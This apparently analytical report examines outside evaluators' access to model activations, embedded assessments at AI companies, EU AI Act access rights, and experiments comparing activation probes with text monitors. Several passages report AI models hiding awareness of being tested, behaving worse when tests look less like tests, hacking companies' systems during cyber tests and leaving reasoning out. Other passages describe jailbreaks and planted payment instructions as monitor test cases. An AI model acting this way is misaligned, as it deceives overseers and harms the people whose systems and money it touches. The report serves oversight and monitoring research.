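Anthropic used probes and a system that describes activations in words to detect when Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but did not say so. The rate was 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness the model expressed. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 to treat tests less like tests, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

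Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should receive activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. If a company uses steering to make its own tests more realistic, outsiders should get an endpoint that does the same. Apollo would apply the same default to every kind of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it or have an equally good alternative.

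The o3 experiment is a good reason to distrust a clean test result. But the researchers altered text, so the experiment supports access to a model's reasoning more directly than access to its activations. The evidence for access to activations comes mainly from Anthropic's measurements of its own models, which are hard to verify. Opus 4.6 showed almost no awareness of being tested in six of the nine alignment evaluations that Anthropic's auditors steered, so Apollo Research goes too far in writing that evaluators must assume such awareness is always present and always affects results.

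Equal access for insiders and outsiders is the most persuasive part of the proposal. If Anthropic needed steering to judge how far to trust its own tests, an outsider without steering can't properly check that judgement. But Apollo has an interest in the proposal, since it evaluates models for the leading companies and would be one of the first to benefit.

### Leaks, escapes and staff time

Companies worry that evaluators could leak the model's design or work out some of its weights. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the company's servers and having evaluators work through a restricted API or on site. They also recommend safeguards that other industries already use, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and a log of every file opened.

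Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive work but leaves the technical details to researchers. Those details matter because an interface flexible enough for research may also let users copy weights, as NNsight's permitted operations show.

Another danger of testing is that an agent with few safeguards and a network connection can do immediate damage. Even AL1 includes models of that kind, while reading activations from a stored transcript doesn't create this risk. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the incidents it had reported took place in third-party environments. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests pre-release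 models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

Staff time is harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that companies don't have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. Staff still have to build the restricted API and supervise its use. Longer evaluations may also delay a release.

### What evaluators have received

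Several outside evaluators have had access that ordinary customers don't get. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and information about known vulnerabilities.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety measures, reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of its report and other materials. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that, for another review on the risks of automated AI research, METR saw five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. These documents let METR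 look for gaps in Anthropic's argument, but not take its own measurements of the model.

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

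### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to what Anthropic's internal risk teams have. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

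Prothom Alo reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "independent evaluators with employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. He didn't specify any type of data in that promise. Amodei's plan would let evaluators examine a model's alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, but press accounts of it don't mention activations either. If Anthropic takes "comparable" permissions literally, outside evaluators should get access to activations, because its internal auditors used them on Opus 4.6.

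OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), with details from the assessors and the press.

| Assessor | Task | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning from training runs, monitoring systems |
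| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | Model internals |

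Only Goodfire's task clearly requires activations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's access includes internal signals from training. This appears to go beyond any access Charnock and colleagues had found in January.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. IT之家 relays a report that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic invested $1 million in the company in 2025. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but OpenAI's customers shouldn't treat its work as an independent audit.

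Apollo has a stronger claim to independence, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. One of its questions is whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable, and activations might help most with that question. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists access to code, datasets, training results with any available reasoning, and checkpoint queries, but not activations.

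Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. It can also ask Apollo to redact evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Such explanations should at least let readers see where the evidence is limited.

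Critics argue that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same report that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The criticism is fair on the published terms, because most employees can talk to colleagues without their employer's permission.

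OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give evaluators a right of access.

### What the law lets each party demand

The European Commission has the strongest legal claim to access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the provider's compliance when the information it has requested isn't enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 doesn't mention activations, but its wording seems broad enough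 to cover them if an evaluation requires them.

Outside evaluators have a weaker claim to access under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in qualified external evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, and to give them "appropriate" access. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

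It is unclear whether the Code requires providers to give outside evaluators access to activations. Apollo Research interprets Appendix 3.4 as saying that in-house evaluators should have activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues apply the same appendix to outside evaluators when they discuss information and time, but they treat white-box access as going beyond the state of the art. An outside evaluator could cite the Code when asking for activations, and the provider could reply that they aren't appropriate in that case. Apollo wants official guidelines to settle the question.

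A bank is entitled mostly to documentation. Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This information must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and training data. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions on matters such as accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output.

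Neither article gives an operator access to activations. Article 25 comes closest, but it covers only high-risk systems. It requires the company that builds such a system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. Assessing people's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk, while answering questions about loan terms probably doesn't. A bank that built a credit-scoring system on Opus 4.6 could try to use this article to negotiate for internal readings. It would have to argue that it couldn't comply without them, which would be difficult if documentation and ordinary testing were enough.

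### What a bank can learn from an evaluator's report

A bank can learn from an evaluator's report whether someone outside the company has seen the evidence behind a safety claim and found it convincing. The bank can also use the report to decide what to test. If evaluators found that a model sometimes ignored a tool's output, the bank could check whether the model ignores results from the bank's own loan calculator.

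Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around testing a developer's specific safety claims. Operators could then see whether a claim covered their use. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so even a thorough report might contain little about how a model behaves when a bank's customers use it.

The model may also have changed since the test. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release. It can change after release too. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, a month after the originals. A bank should therefore compare the version in the report with the version its API calls use.

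Test conditions can be looser or stricter than those of normal service. According to Anthropic, cyber evaluators work with models that have reduced safeguards. Their tests may overstate how much help an attacker would get from the released product, and they can't measure how often the live classifiers would block a bank's legitimate security work.

For other risks, a report could be too reassuring, because the evaluator won't have tested the bank's system prompt, customer records or payment tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo is writing about AI companies, but the same applies to a bank. An agent that sometimes misreads an invoice does far more harm if it can pay the invoice without approval.

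Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If an evaluator runs 300 independent tests and finds none, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

For a bank that sends 20,000 requests a month, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 200 failures a month. This assumes that the bank's requests resemble the evaluator's tests, but the requests may be harder.

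A bank can repeat an evaluator's published behavioural tests through the API, using its own prompts and tools, whenever the model changes. If a finding came from the model's activations, the bank has to ask the provider or the evaluator to repeat the measurement.

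## Experiments on what internal readings add, and on open models as stand-ins

Before a bank asks a provider or an evaluator for readings of a model's activations, it should know what those readings would add to the text it already has. Recent experiments have compared probes with text-only classifiers on the same cases. The activations came from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model like Claude Opus 4.6.

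### Why the text could be enough

A model computes its activations from the text it reads. If *O* is all of that text and the weights stay fixed, the activations are

*A* = *f*(*O*)

where *f* is the model's own computation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that any rule based on *A* can therefore be rewritten as a rule based on *O*. A classifier of unlimited ability that reads the whole text would never do worse than a probe.

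Real text classifiers are limited, and they might have to reproduce much of the model's computation to match a probe. Suppose a provider's training accidentally taught a model to recommend one insurer to anyone who mentions a boat. The activations might contain the insurer's name before it appears in the reply. A text classifier could predict the recommendation only if it had learned this quirk, and an outsider without the weights may have no examples to train it on.

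The argument also assumes that the classifier reads everything the model read, including any hidden system message and the full reasoning. A bank's logs lack these, though the provider could also help by supplying the missing text.

### Probes against monitors that read text

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using synthetic messages written by GPT-4o. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some prompted to do the task and others fine-tuned on the same messages. The six test datasets included medical notes, conversations about mental health and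 requests that involved tools.

The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well but used roughly a million times more compute. The largest prompted models did better. At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary cases, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55 per cent.

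Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test data improved the probes, and with more examples the probes overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. This suggests that a bank with an open model should label some of its own traffic. The result doesn't show that probes adapt better than fine-tuned text monitors, because McKenzie and colleagues did not give those monitors the same extra examples.

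Some of the probe's mistakes resemble those of a keyword filter. It flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery, but not the same question without the word "emergency". It could also misclassify prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering".

Combining probes with text monitors worked better than using probes alone. The team ranked cases by probe score, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Even adding a one-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe on its own improved the results, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. When a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model read only 40 per cent of cases, the combination performed as well as that model did when it read all of them. No combination beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, however, so the probe's only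 advantage over the strongest monitor was that it required less computation.

The method of choosing cases for the language model would need to change on live traffic. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the doubtful ones fell in the middle of the ranking. If only 1 per cent of a bank's conversations were high-stakes, the language model would mostly read ordinary conversations from the middle of the ranking. Two fixed thresholds, as in Google's Gemini cascade, would avoid this.

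### Early detection and its cost

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, made a similar comparison for harmful replies. They used two standard jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-32B and collected 918 replies, 384 of them harmful. The probes read layer 48. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the same 20,000 examples used to train the probes, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters.

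The AUROC column in the table measures performance on finished replies. The next three columns come from a separate test on 518 replies, in which each monitor rescored the text after every 32 characters.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful replies caught (%) | Median first alarm (% of reply) | Safe replies flagged (%) | Extra operations per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8 | 29.1 | 8.1 | 2.3 million |
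| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 61.8 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 10,000 |
| Probe, rolling window | 0.971 | 91.3 | 14.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 million |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 9.1 million |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.995 | 57.5 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 trillion |

Qwen3Guard raised the alarm earlier than the rolling-window probe, although a probe might be expected to detect trouble before it becomes visible in the text. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3Guard's typical first alarm would come at about token 34, compared with token 143 for the probe. These positions are counted from the start of the reply, so they don't show whether either alarm came before the harmful part. The fine-tuned Qwen model did almost perfectly on finished replies but poorly on unfinished ones, so a buyer who needs live detection should ask for results on unfinished text.

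The rolling-window probe raised fewer false alarms than Qwen3Guard, but the test had only 172 safe replies, and the probe flagged about 3 of them to Qwen3Guard's 10. Qwen3Guard might have raised as few with a stricter threshold.

The probe's clear advantage is that it needs far less computation. Qwen3Guard needs about 750,000 times as many extra operations as the rolling-window probe. Replacing Qwen3Guard with the probe saves only roughly a tenth of the total, though, because the 32-billion-parameter model itself accounts for most of the operations. By the formula Guan and colleagues use for text monitors, that model needs about 28 trillion operations to process an exchange of that length. Qwen3Guard adds about 12 per cent to this, and the probe adds almost nothing.

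The estimate for probes assumes that collecting activations adds no overhead, and Gao found that it adds almost none. Capturing the activations from one layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model caused no measurable delay for single requests and slowed batches of eight by 0.067 per cent. The captured data took 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory, depending on text length. These figures exclude the probe's own computation, which is tiny.

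Guan and colleagues also tested using alarms to block replies. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on harmless data had weakened its safety training, raising the jailbreaks' success rate from 5.8 to 50 per cent. Blocking every reply that the rolling-window probe flagged brought the rate down to 4.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8 to 12.4 per cent. An operator that fine-tunes an open model could use this protection, but in a comparison on a smaller model, blocking with Qwen3Guard worked as well as the probe against one jailbreak and slightly better against the other. None of the attacks was adapted to evade the monitors.

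Ordinary training also did better than steering once there were enough examples. With 200 carefully filtered pairs of safe and unsafe replies, the best steering method cut one jailbreak's success rate on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from about 35 to 27 per cent, while training the model to prefer the safe replies cut it only to about 34. With 5,406 pairs, training reduced the rate to 0.3 per cent and steering to 26. Steering might suit an operator that has few examples of a problem. That steering method also increased the average rate at which three models refused harmless requests.

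### What activations add to a text monitor

A probe that does worse than a text monitor could still improve the monitor. Gao tested this on four tasks by comparing a text monitor with a version that also used activations. The table's last column gives the share of target cases caught at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5 per cent.

| What the monitor predicts | What the text monitor uses | AUROC, text alone → with activations | Caught (%), text alone → with activations |
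|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | Words in the message | 0.940 → 0.957 | 37.8 → 64.2 |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | Words, plus forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | 0.899 → 0.935 | 61.3 → 71.9 |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | Words, task details and Qwen forecasts | 0.786 → 0.799 | 5.3 → 2.6 |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | The same kinds of text features and Qwen forecasts | 0.850 → 0.871 | No usable threshold |

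The largest gain is on high-stakes messages, but the text monitor for those messages relied only on their words. The data came from the study by McKenzie and colleagues, in which large prompted models did better than probes, so much of the gain might disappear if the text monitor were a strong language model.

The gain on refusals is more convincing because the text monitor included a language model's forecasts. The gain also persisted on requests absent from the training data, where detection rose from 62.3 to 70.7 per cent. Models differ in which requests they refuse, and Llama's activations at the end of a prompt may already reflect whether it will refuse. A bank could use such a prediction to send a customer to a person without waiting for the refusal. The benefit would be modest, since the refusal appears in the reply soon afterwards.

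Planted instructions matter more to a bank whose agent can make payments, because an attacker might hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to send the money to another account. In this test, the monitor made its prediction just after the agent read such text. At the stricter threshold, the text monitor caught two of 38 cases and the combined monitor caught one. At a looser threshold, both caught the same 22. Gao used one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model and one type of attack, so other layers or larger models might do better. For now, the result gives a bank no reason to replace payment limits and approvals with a probe.

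### Replaying a conversation through another model

A bank that uses Opus 4.6 can run its logs through an open model and put a probe on that model's activations. As with Rakuten's sidecar, the readings would describe the open model, not Opus 4.6, so a replay probe is a kind of text classifier. Guan and colleagues tested this approach by running Qwen2.5-32B on conversations with two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers.

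The probes became less reliable on the other two models' replies. The averaging probe, which had the highest AUROC of any probe on the 32-billion-parameter model's own replies, fell from 0.982 to 0.844 on the first model's replies and to 0.784 on the second's. The rolling-window probe did better, at 0.962 and 0.887, but both text monitors scored higher than it did on both sets of replies. They did so even though, for the Qwen3 model, the probes also had access to its hidden reasoning, while the text monitors had only the prompt and the reply.

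Replay also removes the probe's compute advantage, because the 32-billion-parameter model has not already processed the text and the monitor must run a full forward pass. That pass takes about 28 trillion operations per exchange, roughly eight times as many as Qwen3Guard, while the probe adds only a few million. A four-billion-parameter replay model would need about as many operations as Qwen3Guard. Replay is easier to justify if many probes share the same pass, as Goodfire proposes for Rakuten.

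In another experiment, Guan and colleagues tried to predict harmful answers before the model gave them. They sampled 1,250 responses from the Qwen3 model, often getting both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. Text monitors that saw only the prompt did no better than guessing. The rolling-window probe, applied to a replay of the model's reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.696, while text monitors given the written reasoning reached 0.672 and 0.649. When comparing answers to the same prompt, the text monitors scored higher, at 0.708 and 0.798 against the probe's 0.597.

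Most of the benefit therefore came from access to the reasoning, and reading it as text worked about as well as reading activations. A bank might do better to ask a provider for a score based on the model's full reasoning than one based on activations. A score based on reasoning wouldn't help with a model such as GPT-6 Astra when it leaves the important part out of its reasoning.

### From a score to a reliable alarm

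A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In the planted-instructions test, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases at the stricter threshold. This can happen if, for example, every harmful case scores 8, while 92 of 100 harmless cases score below 8 and the other eight score 9. A harmful case then outranks a harmless one 92 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows at most five false alarms must be above 9, so it misses every harmful case.

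To choose a threshold, an operator needs scores from harmless cases that it didn't use for training. The most cautious choice is the highest of these scores. By the same arithmetic as for an evaluator who finds no failures in 300 tests, 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than *α* takes *m* independent harmless cases, where

(1 − *α*)*ᵐ* ≤ 0.05

This requires 29 harmless cases for a 10 per cent limit, 59 for 5 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent. Gao had only 23 for the browser agent, too few to set a threshold even at 10 per cent. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms because it never raises an alarm.

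Guan and colleagues set their thresholds for finished replies with 51 safe examples, fewer than the 59 that Gao's rule requires for a 5 per cent limit. The thresholds were meant to flag 5 per cent of safe replies, but the averaging probe flagged 19 per cent and the rolling-window probe flagged 12.2 per cent. The text monitors used the same 51 examples and flagged 5.6 and 6.2 per cent, so the small sample may not be the only reason the probes flagged too many.

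Having enough examples doesn't protect against a change in the data. For planted instructions, Gao had 100 harmless cases and set a 10 per cent limit on false alarms. On the test data, the rate was 18.7 per cent for the activation monitor and 20 per cent for the text monitor. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have done this badly only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The new cases must have differed in some way that affected both monitors.

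These rates count a case as a false alarm if any safe attempt at the task triggered the monitor, and each case had up to ten attempts. As with NLA descriptions, more checks produce more false alarms. If each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten checks have a 40 per cent chance of at least one. A bank whose monitor checks an agent at every step should therefore set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per task, because staff will have to review whole tasks.

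An average can also hide that alarms are concentrated in one kind of task. At the 5 per cent limit, the text monitor's two false alarms and all its correct detections came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. Similarly, one department in a bank could get nearly all the false alarms while the overall rate looked acceptable.

A bank can easily collect 299 harmless conversations, but examples of real failures are scarcer. Two detections out of 38 are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 0.6 to 17.8 per cent. With so few failures to test on, a bank could limit its monitor's false alarms and still have little idea how many failures the monitor misses.

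### When an open model gives the same answers

Researchers who can't see inside a closed model can also study an open model that gives the same answers and assume that the findings apply to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage.

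They measured each answer by its log-odds:

*ℓ* = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

The log-odds of "yes" over "no" equal *z* · *v*, where *z* is the final hidden state and *v* is the output matrix's row for "yes" minus its row for "no". This follows from the same geometry that revealed the size of closed models. The difference between the two log-probabilities from an API therefore measures the closed model's final hidden state along one direction.

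To find out which parts of a prompt mattered, the team deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in *ℓ*, which they call the sentence's attribution. They compared models using *r*², which is 1 if a straight line predicts one model's numbers perfectly from the other's and 0 if it doesn't help at all. For the typical pair of models, *r*² was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. In every pair, the models agreed less on attributions than on predictions.

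For example, suppose a bank's loan contract has a clause that allows early repayment without a fee, and a summary table that also lists the fee as zero. Two models both answer that there is no fee, but one relies on the clause and the other on the table. Their answers match on every contract where the clause and table agree. If the bank introduces a fee and updates only the clause, the models will give different answers. Comparing their answers on the old contracts could not have revealed this difference, but deleting the clause from those contracts and asking again would have.

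Predictions agree partly because both models are usually right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, *r*² was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was no. On questions that both models answer correctly, attributions can even agree more than predictions do. An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* stated, without this qualification, that agreement on predictions substantially overstates agreement on behaviour. The later result makes matching answers even weaker evidence, because models that give the same answer can differ in confidence as well as in reasons.

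Internal measurements did not solve the problem. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a typical *r*² of 0.90, but an open model's average attention explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in a closed model's attributions. The geometry helps to explain why similar internals can go with different reasons. If deleting a sentence changes the final hidden state by Δ*z*, the attribution is

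Δ*ℓ* = ‖Δ*z*‖ ‖*v*‖ cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

The open models largely agreed on the size of the change, ‖Δ*z*‖, with a typical *r*² of 0.84. They agreed much less on its direction relative to "yes" and "no", where *r*² was 0.20. A sentence may therefore cause a large change in two models but push one towards "yes" and the other towards "no".

Even identical attributions would not prove that two models work the same way inside. They show which sentences affect the answer, and different computations can produce the same effects. Finding a feature or circuit in Llama makes it reasonable to hypothesize that GPT-4o has it too, but only someone with access to GPT-4o's internals could confirm this.

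Stand-ins can be more useful for the narrower task of finding which parts of an input affect the output. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) proposes using a small model's explanations only after a statistical check shows that it behaves like the larger model on similar inputs. In tests on 12 models, including GPT-4o, explanations from the small models were over 90 per cent faithful to the larger ones. The check still requires querying the larger model, and the method explains the input's effect, not the model's internal computation.

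Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because those models return no log-probabilities. A bank could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this is too crude for small changes in probability. If deleting a sentence lowers the chance of "yes" from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the log-odds fall by 2.3, which is a large change. But in 100 tries, the bank would typically see about one "no" after the deletion and none before it, a difference too small to measure reliably.

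Large effects are easier to find. The bank can change the fee clause but not the table, and check whether Opus 4.6's answer changes. This tests the model the bank uses, whereas an attention map from an open model might not apply to that model.

### Gains, savings and untested uses

The table shows what these comparisons mean for an operator and how far anyone has tested the same use on a closed model.

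| Use | Result on open models | Evidence from closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a refusal | Activations improve on text | No matched comparison |
| Finding high-stakes messages | A gain over weaker text monitors, a saving against the strongest | No matched comparison |
| Detecting harmful requests or replies | Mainly a saving | Google's and Anthropic's cascades also show large savings |
| Detecting planted instructions | No gain in the one test | No matched comparison |
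| Explaining a closed model through an open one | Similar answers and attention don't establish similar reasons | Tests of predictions and attributions only |
| Detecting unstated test awareness or deliberate failure | No matched comparison | Anthropic's readings of test awareness have no direct check |

The compute savings from probes go to whoever runs the model. A provider that screens billions of conversations has a strong reason to use probes, but a bank can afford a text monitor. To screen 20,000 exchanges a month of the length used in the harmful-reply test, Qwen3Guard would need about 68,000 trillion operations, which a GPU sustaining 100 trillion operations per second could finish in about 11 minutes. Saving compute is therefore a poor reason for the bank to negotiate for access to activations.

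Detecting problems that leave no sign in the text would be a better reason to use internal readings, but it is also the hardest use to test. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. To find out, researchers would need cases where they know what the model is concealing, such as those Anthropic created by training Claude Haiku 3.5 to hide its biases. They would also need to give a strong text monitor the same cases and the same number of training examples. None of the comparisons described here does this for a closed frontier model.

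A bank could run its own smaller test on misquoted loan terms. It would run an open model on the task, label a few hundred replies, and train one classifier on the text and another on the text and activations together. The text classifier should also get the loan documents so that it can compare the quoted fee with the real one. If adding activations doesn't reduce mistakes on new contracts, the bank has little reason to pay a provider for the same kind of probe.
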